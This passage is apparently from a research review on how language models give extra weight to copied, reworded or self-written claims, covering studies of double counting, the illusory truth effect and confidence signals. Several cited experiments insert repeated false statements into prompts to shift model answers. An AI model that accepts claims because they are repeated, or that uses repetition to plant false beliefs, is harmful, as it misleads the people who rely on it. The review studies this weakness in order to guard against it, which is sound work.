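| Three outlets, different wording | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

A model that gave copies no weight would accept as many claims after three copies as after one report. Llama changed its answer to "true" on 52 of the 80 claims and never changed in the other direction. Phi4 changed its answer to "true" on 55. The share of claims Gemini Pro accepted rose from 64% to 76%, which was not a significant increase. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so its share had little room to rise.

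The effect also appeared when the models could answer "unsure", so the yes-or-no format doesn't explain it. With that option, phi4 called 33% of the claims true after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini Pro went from 11% to 59%, a clearer rise than in the yes-or-no version.

Some of the effect comes from the different outlet names rather than repetition. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims, so the effect in Llama depended entirely on the different names. The names had less effect on phi4, which still accepted three times as many claims after three copies from one outlet as after one report.

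The note about the shared source had no significant effect on Llama or phi4, but with it Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims. That was an overcorrection, because three copies are worth one report, and Gemini Pro had accepted 64% of these claims after a single report. With the note, it also rejected every true statement about an invented person. It accepted only 1% of the claims when a plain table listed the same wire-story number beside each report, so it wasn't just reacting to the note's wording. It seems to have treated the shared origin as a reason to doubt the claims. A note that falsely described the copies as independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance.

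More copies did not always persuade more. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, though still far more than after one. The longer prompt doesn't explain this for phi4, which accepted 93% when the three copies stood among seven unrelated reports. Perhaps ten identical texts look suspicious. (Kawada and Kellis also found that models discount exact repetition.)

Prior knowledge offered some protection. Three copies of a falsehood about a well-known fact raised phi4's acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%, and Gemini Pro's from 6% to 16%. The supplier's limit is more like a claim about an invented person, which a model can't check against prior knowledge.

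### How much a related report should count

The news experiment has a clear standard for copies, but not for reports that are only partly independent. Shao and colleagues built a task in which the right estimate is known for every degree of dependence. A yes-or-no question has a hidden answer, two sources each give three reports on it, and each report is correct with a probability of 0.65. The correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt includes all these numbers and shows which reports share a source, and the model has to estimate the probability that the answer is "yes".

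The dependence arises in two steps. Each source first forms a view, which is right with probability $a$. Each of its reports then passes on that view, but reverses it with probability $e$. For a correlation of 0.3, $a$ is about 0.749 and $e$ about 0.199. The probability that all three reports are "yes" when the answer is yes is

$$a(1-e)^3 + (1-a)e^3 \approx 0.387.$$

Swapping $a$ and $1-a$ gives the probability of three "yes" reports when the answer is no, about 0.135. So they are 2.87 times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no. For a single "yes" report, the ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. For independent reports, these ratios multiply, so the three reports are worth $\log 2.87/\log 1.86$, or 1.70, independent ones. The bell-curve formula gives 1.88, which is close but not exact for yes-or-no reports. At a correlation of 0.6, the exact figure is 1.27.

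Suppose yes and no start out equally likely and all six reports are "yes". The right probability of yes is 98% if the reports are independent, 89% at a correlation of 0.3, 83% at 0.6, and 78% if each source's reports are copies of one another.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. In this experiment, the instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. With six "yes" reports, a model that obeys will always answer 78%. That is correct for copies but 20 points too low for independent reports, even though the three reports in each set share a source label in both cases.

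Shao and colleagues scored each model by its average squared distance from the right probability, with and without the instruction. The square root of that score gives a typical error in percentage points:

| Correlation within a source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, no instruction | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same, told to count once | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
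| Claude Haiku 5.5, no instruction | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| The same, told to count once | 21 | 16 | 11 | 3 |

Opus and Sol already gave almost exactly the right probability without the instruction, so it could only make their answers worse. They followed it perfectly, which meant ignoring the later reports even when those added good evidence.

When each source's three reports were copies, Haiku gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of 1, although the prompt stated that the correlation was 1. An instruction to count each source once almost eliminated this error. But Haiku followed the instruction just as closely when the reports were independent, and its typical error rose from 12 points to 21.

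The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, improved for a different reason. Without the instruction, it ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability from the prompt in 53% of its answers. The instruction reduced its typical error for independent reports from 28 points to 25. Luna hardly ever gave the answer the instruction called for, except when that answer was the starting probability anyway. Being told to use one report per source seems to have made it use the reports a little more. At the other correlations, its gains were so small that they could be zero.

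A gentler instruction told the model that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This did almost no harm, but it reduced Haiku's squared error on copies by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the instruction to count once. So the best instruction depends on which mistake a model makes, and finding that out requires testing the model with and without the instruction.

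Opus and Sol were also given the numbers behind the dependence, which an agent usually doesn't have. The shop's agent, for instance, won't find a correlation written beside its notes. With those numbers, both models matched the exact answer on all 998 questions. In a follow-up that described the dependence only in words, Opus matched it on 319 and Sol on 435. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since nobody could work out the exact answer from a verbal description.

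### The same report in new words

An agent seldom repeats a claim word for word across its notes, summaries and plans. Rewording a claim doesn't change the evidence for it. Opus and Sol treated paraphrases and verbatim copies almost identically when the prompt showed where each came from. Results for other models varied. In the news experiment, Gemini Pro accepted more falsehoods after three different wordings than after three identical copies, while Llama accepted fewer.

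In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 passages from the web. Naphade then gave models up to ten passages that opposed their initial answer, either different passages or paraphrases of a single one. Paraphrases changed the answers of all four models more often, which looks like a strong illusory truth effect. A Gemini model, for example, changed its answer 76% of the time with paraphrases and 64% of the time with different passages.

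When different passages did change an answer, however, it took only 1.3 to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. So a second independent passage had more effect than a second paraphrase, and paraphrases had the greater effect only in larger numbers. The collection has fewer than five passages per side for the average question, whereas a model could write as many paraphrases as the experiment required. If the different passages ran out first, the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer. Naphade did not test verbatim copies, so the comparison can't show whether rewording a passage has more effect than repeating it word for word.

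In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) found that neither copies nor paraphrases of a document helped models answer questions correctly. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means putting search results into a model's context window. The questions were about fictional events, and all the documents supported the right answer. A Llama model with 8 billion weights answered 73% of 1,900 questions correctly with one document, 72% with either five copies or five paraphrases, and 88% with five separately written documents.

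The two experiments measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Naphade's. Naphade tested whether repetition could make models give up an answer they already had. With the fictional events, the models had no earlier answer to give up. Most of their mistakes presumably came from failing to find or understand the answer in the text, and a reader who misses something once can easily miss it again in a copy. Ross and colleagues did not report confidence, so the copies may have made the models more confident without making them right more often.

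Repetition may also matter more when sources disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) with contradictory claims about invented entities. In Ross and colleagues' summary of the results, repeating one source verbatim swayed models as strongly as agreement among several sources. Krishna, Harit and colleagues write in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) that repetition could even reverse a model's preference for one source over another.

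Naphade found the opposite pattern. When the context already contained one passage for each side, models changed their answers less often, and paraphrases lost some of their advantage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, help to explain how both can happen. They gave models evidence about fictional claims in the form of a network, in which several routes could lead from a study to the claim. One observation might appear as a result, a conclusion and a table entry, for instance. They then asked for the probability that the claim was true:

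| Model | One study, one route | One study, five routes | Five studies, one route each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B raised its probability nearly as much for one study reached five ways as for five separate studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini lowered their probabilities when the same study appeared again. A lower probability did not mean that the model had counted the sources correctly, since Qwen3-8B counted five sources where there was one.

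When one study supported the claim and another opposed it, giving the supporting study four extra routes raised the probability by about five points in both Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, the two models that repetition had previously made less sure. Their final verdicts stayed the same, so a comparison that counted only changed answers, like Naphade's comparison of paraphrases with different passages, would not have detected the change. Qwen3-1.7B, whose judgments had not changed before, judged the claim "supported" 69 percentage points more often. Disagreement therefore made repetition more persuasive in three of these four models, and differences in measurement explain only part of the conflict with Naphade's finding.

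### Knowing that two reports share a source

A model could double count because it doesn't notice that two reports have the same origin, or because it notices but doesn't act on it. Krishna and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using medical trials, which often lead to several papers. In one case, an initial report described a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They then offered a later analysis of the same trial and a report of a different trial.

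GPT-5.5 correctly identified the independent study in all ten attempts when asked directly, and did the same for two other treatments. In separate calls, the researchers asked it to combine the initial report with the later analysis and judge the claim. It marked the later analysis as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts. It handled exact repeats and cases with no new evidence correctly in all 45 attempts.

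The later analysis is harder to judge than a copy because it can contain new results, so a somewhat higher rating for the claim would be reasonable. The mistake was calling it a second independent study. The 15 attempts cover only three treatments, with five runs each, so they show that the error occurs reliably in those cases, but not how common it is in medicine.

On two further treatments, telling GPT-5.5 to group reports by trial reduced the error from four of five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trials. Smaller Qwen and Gemma models made the error every time, with or without that instruction. Similarly, in the news experiment, Gemini Pro responded to information about the source, while the small local models mostly ignored it.

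Information about sources can also weaken good evidence. Shao and colleagues cite a case from *Copies or Sources?* (2026), in which Gao, Li and colleagues compared models' answers with the exact answer for a set of independent sensors. Statements about the sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or one to three percentage points for a belief near 50%. This loss is much smaller than the one Opus and Sol showed from counting once, but it is in the same direction, as is Gemini Pro's rejection of true claims.

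### One claim in the notes, the summary and the plan

Suppose the shop's agent starts Tuesday with three texts in its context window, and the supplier's order limit in all three comes from a single reading of one email. The agent's notes give the limit as 100 orders a day. A summary of Monday's work mentions "the supplier's daily cap of 100", and the plan for the week is to send 100 orders on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday.

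If the agent wrote the summary and the plan from its notes, the three texts count as one report, and the right probability is still 90%. Treating them as independent would give odds of 729 to 1, or 99.9%. If the agent reread the email before writing the plan, it might have caught a misreading, though not a mistake in the email itself. At a correlation of 0.5, the notes and the plan would then count as 1.33 reports, which gives odds of about 19 to 1, or 95%.

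None of the experiments used an agent's own files. The medical one is perhaps the closest, because its reports differed in wording and purpose and the model had to notice their common origin without a reminder. In the news experiment, three copies from a single outlet had less effect on the small models than copies from three outlets. This suggests that it may matter whether an agent's files look like one source or several, and a notes file, a summary and a plan could look like several.

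Software could remove the duplicates before the agent reads them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this by inserting claims into real news articles and showing the judge only one report from each group of copies. The share of reworded falsehoods that phi4 accepted fell from 67% to 14%, while the share of truths it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Removing duplicates would also help any rule that admits records by majority, since each copy would otherwise be counted as a separate vote.

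The duplicates are hard to find. A standard test for matching text caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but when three language models rewrote 200 articles each, it caught none of the rewrites. A test that checks how many of the names, dates and numbers in a later report are missing from the earlier one did better. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. An agent's plan can also add details to the note it is based on. For example, "Send 100 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday" contains a number and two days that weren't in the note about the limit.

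Unlike a news reader, an agent can record the origin of a claim while the origin is still in its context window. If the notes contain "limit of 100 a day, from Monday's email" and the plan contains only "stay within the limit in the notes", the claim appears once and the agent doesn't need to detect copies later. Labelling all three copies with the same email would be less reliable, since the label might have no effect on a model like phi4 and might make one like Gemini Pro stop treating the claim as true. A blanket instruction to count the agent's files as one source would discard real evidence if, for example, the supplier later confirmed the limit by phone and the agent recorded that in the same file.

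## Which signs of confidence rise when text is repeated

Repetition probably sways people by making a statement easier to process. A standard language model does as much computation for a familiar word as for a surprising one, so it has no direct counterpart to people's faster reading of familiar text. The closest measurable equivalent is the probability the model gives to the text. Researchers often report this as perplexity, which is 1 divided by the sequence likelihood and is low for predictable text. For example, an answer with a sequence likelihood of 0.71 has a perplexity of about 1.4.

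Probability can play the role in models that fluency plays in people only if repetition makes a sentence more probable and models judge more probable sentences to be truer. The evidence is very good that repetition raises probability, but much weaker that probability affects judgments.

### How repetition raises the probability of a sentence

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated a sentence 100 times and measured the probability that a small model with 750 million weights gave each word in each copy. For instance, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off.

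Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were already fairly probable, which includes most of what a model writes. It also helps explain why models get stuck repeating a sentence. In one of their examples, the model wrote that a crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then kept repeating that sentence.

Newer models show the effect too. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured it in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, using up to 200 copies of each sentence. They report log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because these still rise visibly when the probability $p$ is close to 1. After one copy, the typical token already had a probability above 0.95, or log-odds of about 3. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies, then slowly in most models. After 200 copies, they ranged from 6 (odds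 of about 400 to 1) in a small Llama model to 18 (about 66 million to 1) in a Gemma model.

Later copies still make a large difference after each token's probability reaches 0.95. At that probability, the model repeats a whole 20-token sentence 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). At log-odds of 6, each token has a probability of 0.9975, and the model repeats the whole sentence 95% of the time. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before picking one. Under a common setting, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one left, so the model can't leave the loop at that token. It took 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model, for half of the sentences to reach this threshold at every token.

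An agent's notes seldom contain the same sentence dozens of times in a row, but the effect also occurs when only part of a sentence repeats. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept two tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced the rest with random ones in every copy. After several copies, the probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if it directly followed the first, and to 0.2 if other tokens separated them. If a dozen differently worded notes all mention a "limit" of "100", the model should therefore become more likely to write "100" after "limit".

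This doesn't mean that the model believes the limit more. Yan and colleagues found the same effect in strings of random words, which are neither true nor false. When they repeated "Answer is A" to a Llama model, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1, although there was no question to answer. A person who had read the line ten times would also expect to see it again, whether or not they believed it.

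### Where the copying comes from

Researchers usually attribute the effect to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Once the agent has written "the limit is", an induction head can find the same words in the notes and raise the probability of "100", whether or not that is the correct limit. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some neurons in the middle layers detect repeated patterns and others near the output amplify the copying.

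A model can also copy the same words with different degrees of confidence. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, took loops that a small model had fallen into after ordinary text, then showed it each repeated passage twice without that text. The model produced the same words in both cases. After ordinary text it gave them a high probability from the start, but after the bare repetition the probability started lower and rose over several cycles. The attention heads responsible were partly different in the two cases. After the bare repetition, some heads made continuing the loop less likely, and this effect grew with each cycle.

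It is less clear why models learn to copy like this. Yan and colleagues point to the training text. In the English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again, so a model has to learn this pattern to predict such text well. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared models trained on the same text. Starting from two random tokens and always taking the most probable next one, Pythia models ended up repeating a single token forever in 37% to 80% of runs, while GPT-Neo models did so in at most 5%. This suggests that something besides the training text and the size of the model matters. However, the models were given only two tokens at a time, so the test is weak evidence about an agent with a page of notes.

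Yan and colleagues found stronger reinforcement in larger models, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models get stuck in loops less often. On competition maths problems at low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Pipis and colleagues argue that loops mostly begin because a model hasn't learned what to do next, and restating a known fact is easy. Reinforcement then keeps the loop going. A large model could therefore respond strongly to repetition and still start fewer loops.

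### Do models judge probable text to be better?

The evidence comes mainly from models that grade other models' answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) found that model judges gave higher marks than human graders did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the model finds predictable, whether or not the judges had written it themselves. The comparison with people matters because predictable answers may also be better written, and human graders should have favoured them just as much if that were the whole explanation.

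Later work suggests a weaker link. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judges' preferences between answers in different languages with the difference in the answers' perplexity. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was still more inclined to choose an English answer if the other was in Chinese.

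*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether perplexity explains why judges favour their own answers. If it did, the favouritism should disappear among answers that are all highly predictable. But in the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, favouritism persisted on coding problems, measuring 1.48 on a scale where 1 means none. On health questions it measured 1.03, so there was little favouritism to explain.

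None of these experiments closely matches the illusory truth effect. The judges mostly rated quality, not truth, and the answers differed in much more than their probability. A better test would word one false claim in two ways, one more predictable than the other, and ask a model to rate the truth of each. This would be the counterpart of printing a sentence in clear or faint colours. If the more probable wording got the higher truth rating, the next question would be whether this explains the rise in truth ratings after repetition that *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* found in some models but not in others.

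### Four signals from the same conversations

A more direct approach is to let a model repeat itself and see which signs of confidence rise. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, 200 trivia questions. After the model answered, Tran either asked for the answer again, agreed with it, challenged it and supplied a wrong answer, or challenged it and supplied the right one. The first answer was still in the context window, so the model could read it before answering again.

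Tran measured sequence likelihood, P(True), verbalized confidence and the output of a probe, a small statistical model that reads the network's internal activity. Tran trained the probe to tell right first answers from wrong ones and then left it unchanged. The table shows how many of the 200 answers changed, followed by the average change in each signal. All four signals run from 0 to 1.

| User's message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Verbalized confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
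|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Supplies a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Supplies the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

(Most of the 15 in the last row are mistakes by the automatic marking, not real losses.)

When the user only asked again, the model received no new evidence and its answers became slightly less accurate. Its confidence rose when measured by sequence likelihood, fell in its own statements, and hardly changed when measured by P(True). Self-reinforcement would produce this rise in sequence likelihood, since the model was writing words already in its context window. Tran likewise interprets sequence likelihood as a measure of how fluently the model repeats itself.

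The fall in verbalized confidence was also unjustified. The model's stated confidence was already far too low, averaging 0.28 in one comparison when 59% of its answers were right. It fell even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose to 85%. It seems to have fallen whenever the conversation continued, whatever the user said.

The signals also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Before the follow-up, sequence likelihood and P(True) were each higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time. For verbalized confidence the figure was 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. After a user had argued for a wrong answer, which gave the model text to copy, sequence likelihood fell to only 63%, while P(True) stayed at 86% and verbalized confidence rose to 73%.

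The probe was trained to predict whether an answer was correct, yet its output rose by 0.38 when the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer. The rise was 0.32 when Tran tested the probe on questions left out of its training. Its output also rose when the model switched to the right answer. In this model, the probe seems to have tracked whichever answer the model was settling on, whether or not it was correct.

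### The errors that asking again did not fix

The model got 81 of the 200 questions wrong, and asking again fixed none of them. Tran then tried other remedies on the same errors. Asking repeatedly had fixed two by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. An "I don't know" turn fixed five. Inviting the model to abstain if it wasn't confident made it abstain on 94% of the errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had got right both times. It answered the rest of the errors wrong again.

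Starting a new chat with the original question fixed none of the errors. The model always picked the most probable token, so the same question should lead to much the same answer. Separate context windows don't supply independent opinions, so the shop's agent would learn little from asking itself the same question in a new session with the same notes.

Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. The answer could also come from a document. In tests of this model and three that Tran tested later, a search step picked one sentence from texts about each question. Sentences containing the right answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while sentences without it fixed 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer could also make correct answers wrong. When the models had already answered a question correctly twice, they were right only 30% to 78% of the time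 after reading one. This suggests that "check the supplier's limit again" is a poor instruction for the agent unless the check finds a text that states the limit. A loosely related email might even lead the agent to replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

Tran's trivia errors came from what the model learned in training, though, while the shop's error is in a note. An agent with no other evidence might abandon a figure from its notes more easily than a model abandons an answer it learned in training.

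### What held up on other models

The results on persistent errors mostly held up. Tran decided in advance that the claim would fail for a model if any message without an answer repaired 15% of that model's persistent errors. On a second set of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on three other models, asking again, starting a new chat and offering the option to abstain each repaired at most 5% in the main results, and the "I don't know" turn repaired up to 10%. But when another model helped mark the answers, the "I don't know" turn repaired exactly 15% for Llama-3-8B, so the claim is uncertain for that model. Supplied answers repaired fewer of Mistral's errors than first counted, because some of its long replies named the right answer but rejected it.

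The confidence results generalized less well to other models. Verbalized confidence fell after all four messages in every data set for Qwen2.5-7B, but this happened in no other model family. In Phi-4 it rose after all four. In four further models, sequence likelihood still rose when the question was asked again, except in Mistral, and P(True) changed by no more than 0.03. The average probe output fell in three of the four. On questions the probe wasn't trained on, its output clearly rose for persistent errors only in Qwen2.5-7B and, after some repairs to the data, Llama-3-8B.

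These confidence results were exploratory. Tran had predicted that verbalized confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell by 0.17. The disagreement between the signals holds across models, but the particular pattern in the table does not.

### Repeating a false statement before the question

Tran repeated a question and varied the reply to it. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, repeated a false claim. They took trivia questions that each of four models could answer and put a false statement in front of them one, two, five or ten times. Before "Who directed 2001: A Space Odyssey?", for instance, the model read that Alfred Hitchcock directed it. The models then gave the right answer this often:

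| Copies of the false statement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 92% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 78% | 64% | 59% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 52% | 35% | 29% | 27% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 83% | 36% | 23% | 18% | 16% |

As in people, most of the effect came from the first few repetitions. The second copy lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than the first did. GPT-4o did better when instructed to give the true answer, still getting 81% right after ten copies.

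False information raised the models' confidence in some comparisons and lowered it in others. Fastowski and Kasneci report that uncertainty could rise by up to 57% when false information led a model to a wrong answer. But even after one false statement, uncertainty was lower for these wrong answers than for the wrong answers models gave without false information. Repeating the statement lowered uncertainty further, in some cases below its level on questions asked without false information. In one example, about Rambo's first name, repetition instead raised GPT-3.5's uncertainty.

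Competition between two answers could explain why uncertainty would first rise and then fall. Entropy, one of the measures that Fastowski and Kasneci used, is highest when the options are equally probable. If a model gives "Hitchcock" a probability of 1% and "Kubrick" 99%, the entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, is 0.06. If one false statement raises "Hitchcock" to 50%, entropy rises to 0.69, and if ten copies raise it to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. An experiment with one copy could therefore suggest that false information leaves models unsure, and an experiment with ten could suggest that it leaves them confident, even though the false answer becomes more probable in both.

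The later gain in certainty is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the averages cover only wrong answers, which became more common with more copies, so each average comes from a different set of questions. Second, all the measures come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the answer is "Alfred Hitchcock" and the name appears ten times in the prompt, copying alone would make those tokens more probable. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that repetition mattered, because the models switched to wrong answers on questions they had answered correctly.

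### Long contexts that also contain new arguments

Beliefs can also shift over a long context for reasons other than repetition. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after debates, persuasion and reading long texts. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27% of its positions and GPT-5 changed 14%.

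These shifts are large, but the models were reading arguments as well as restatements, and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. To test whether specific information caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases when 200 of these sentences were hidden. They conclude that the broader framing of the texts moved the models more than particular facts did.

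Something like repetition could be part of the cause, since a long political book makes the same point in many ways. But after 200 sentences are hidden, the thousands that remain still contain arguments, so the test can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the arguments. It would help to compare a model that has read 80,000 tokens of new text with one that has read the same 5,000 tokens sixteen times. If both shifted equally, repetition would be a serious candidate.

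The models' stated positions and behaviour also changed by different amounts. After researching a topic on the web, GPT-5 changed 2% of its stated positions but 10% of its choices in tasks where each option implied a position. Over ten rounds of persuasion, stated positions mostly changed early, while behaviour kept changing.

Suppose the shop's software asks the owner to confirm any figure that the agent is less than 80% sure of. If the software uses sequence likelihood, the supplier's limit may pass the check just because the notes, the summary and the plan all contain "100". If it uses verbalized confidence, the result may depend on which model the shop runs and how long the session has lasted. P(True) looks like the safest of the three, because in Tran's experiment it barely changed when the model only repeated itself. But it fell sharply when a user insisted on a wrong answer, and a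 mistaken note could mislead the agent from the first reading if the agent can't check it.

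## Claims that people and models produced themselves

The shop's agent wrote its own note about the supplier's limit, whereas most statements in the experiments on repetition came from someone else. People can come to believe a claim because they made it, and some language models are more confident in an answer when the context shows that it is theirs. The effect of making a claim is easy to confuse with the effect of repetition, because anyone who makes a claim also encounters it once more.

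### Saying is believing

*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the classic experiment, which Higgins and Rholes published in 1978. Participants read a short essay about a person whose behaviour could be judged favourably or unfavourably. In an example from Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), a man called Michael finishes whatever he decides to do and rarely changes his mind, even when he should. A reader might call him persistent or stubborn. The participants then described the person to a listener, who had to identify the person from the description. They knew beforehand whether the listener liked or disliked the person.

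Participants slanted their descriptions to suit the listener. When they later tried to recall the original essay, their memories had the same slant, even after two weeks. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect.

Someone who writes that Michael is stubborn also reads the sentence, so repetition might explain the result. Higgins and Rholes found no effect when participants expected to write a description but never did, which shows that knowing the listener's opinion isn't enough to produce the effect. But these participants hadn't read a slanted description either. An experimenter would have to have one participant read another's description to separate the effect of writing from that of reading.

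In Echterhoff and colleagues' first experiment, everyone wrote a description of a person under the same conditions and then learned whether the listener had identified the person. Participants' memories took on the slant of their descriptions only if the listener had succeeded. Both groups had written and read their own slanted sentences, so exposure to the words can't be the whole cause. In a second experiment, the slant appeared in memory when the listener belonged to the participant's own group but not when the listener was an outsider. The difference depended on how much participants trusted the listener's judgment of other people.

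Their explanation is that people come to rely on a description when someone else seems to share it. Pinelli et al. (2022) go further and say the memory bias requires this shared reality, which may be too strong. In a 2002 experiment by Todorov, which Echterhoff and colleagues cite, some participants were explicitly told to slant their descriptions. Their memories still showed the slant, although their impressions of the person no longer did.

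It is partly reasonable to trust a description more after a listener succeeds in using it, because a description that works is more likely to be accurate. The shop's agent could get much less informative feedback. If it sends 100 orders a day and the supplier never complains, a limit of 100 may seem confirmed, but the supplier would also accept 100 orders if the limit were 500.

### Lies about childhood

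Lying is a harder test, because liars know that the claim is false when they make it. Polage's experiments gave mixed results. *Fabrication deflation* (2004) reported that most participants thought an event less likely to have happened after they had lied about it. In *Fabrication inflation increases as source monitoring ability decreases* (2012), belief rose more for events that participants had lied about than for control events. The rise was more common among people who lied often and felt uncomfortable about it.

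Polage (2017), in *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, separated making up a lie from telling it. The 45 students in the analysis rated whether 21 events had happened to them before the age of ten, from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). For each student, the experimenter picked four events with low ratings, ideally 2. The student wrote false accounts of two of them, answering questions such as where they were and who was with them. In an interview, the student then tried to convince the experimenter that one of these events and one of the others had really happened. Two weeks later, ratings had risen by these amounts:

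| | Told in the interview | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Written first | 1.51 | 0.80 |
| Not written | 1.02 | 0.44 |

Even the events that students neither wrote nor talked about gained 0.44 points. Polage had chosen events with low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise on a second test, so only the differences between conditions are informative. Telling a lie added a significant 0.65 points on average, while the 0.43 points added by writing one were not significant.

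Polage concludes that telling a lie increases belief in it and that creating one without telling it does not. The data support the first claim better than the second. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.2 points for telling and −0.2 to 1.1 for writing, so writing could matter just as much. Polage also acknowledges that some students may have kept up the lie on the final questionnaire. Ratings for lies told in the interview rose by 1.27 points on average, which would take a rating of 2 only to about 3.3 on the eight-point scale.

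When a student wrote an account of an event and then told it, the student produced the same claim twice. Belief rose 0.49 points more for these events than for those the student only told, but the difference was not significant. In *Liar, liar*, Polage (2018) had people lie in two separate sessions. Consistently claiming that a false event had happened increased their belief in it, and consistently denying a true event reduced their belief in it by a larger amount.

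Much heavier repetition had no effect in *Adopting a fictitious autobiography* (2020). Participants took on a fake life story through acting, keeping a journal and convincing interviewers. After they admitted the truth, and again a year later, they believed the invented events no more or less than before. The admission may have worked like a "false" label, or a whole invented life may be harder to mistake for one's own than a single plausible event.

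None of these studies had a group that only heard someone else tell the same lie equally often, so they can't show how much of the rise comes from authorship and how much from repetition. They do suggest that results vary between people because someone who remembers inventing a story has a good reason to reject it, while someone who remembers only the details does not. An agent is always in the second position. If it writes down a guess, or a lesson from a lucky result, it will later find a plain statement with no sign of its origin.

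### The same answer, visible or hidden

An experimenter can completely erase a language model's memory of an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this to test how a model treats its own earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The model answered, received advice and answered again. For the second answer, the context window contained either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place.

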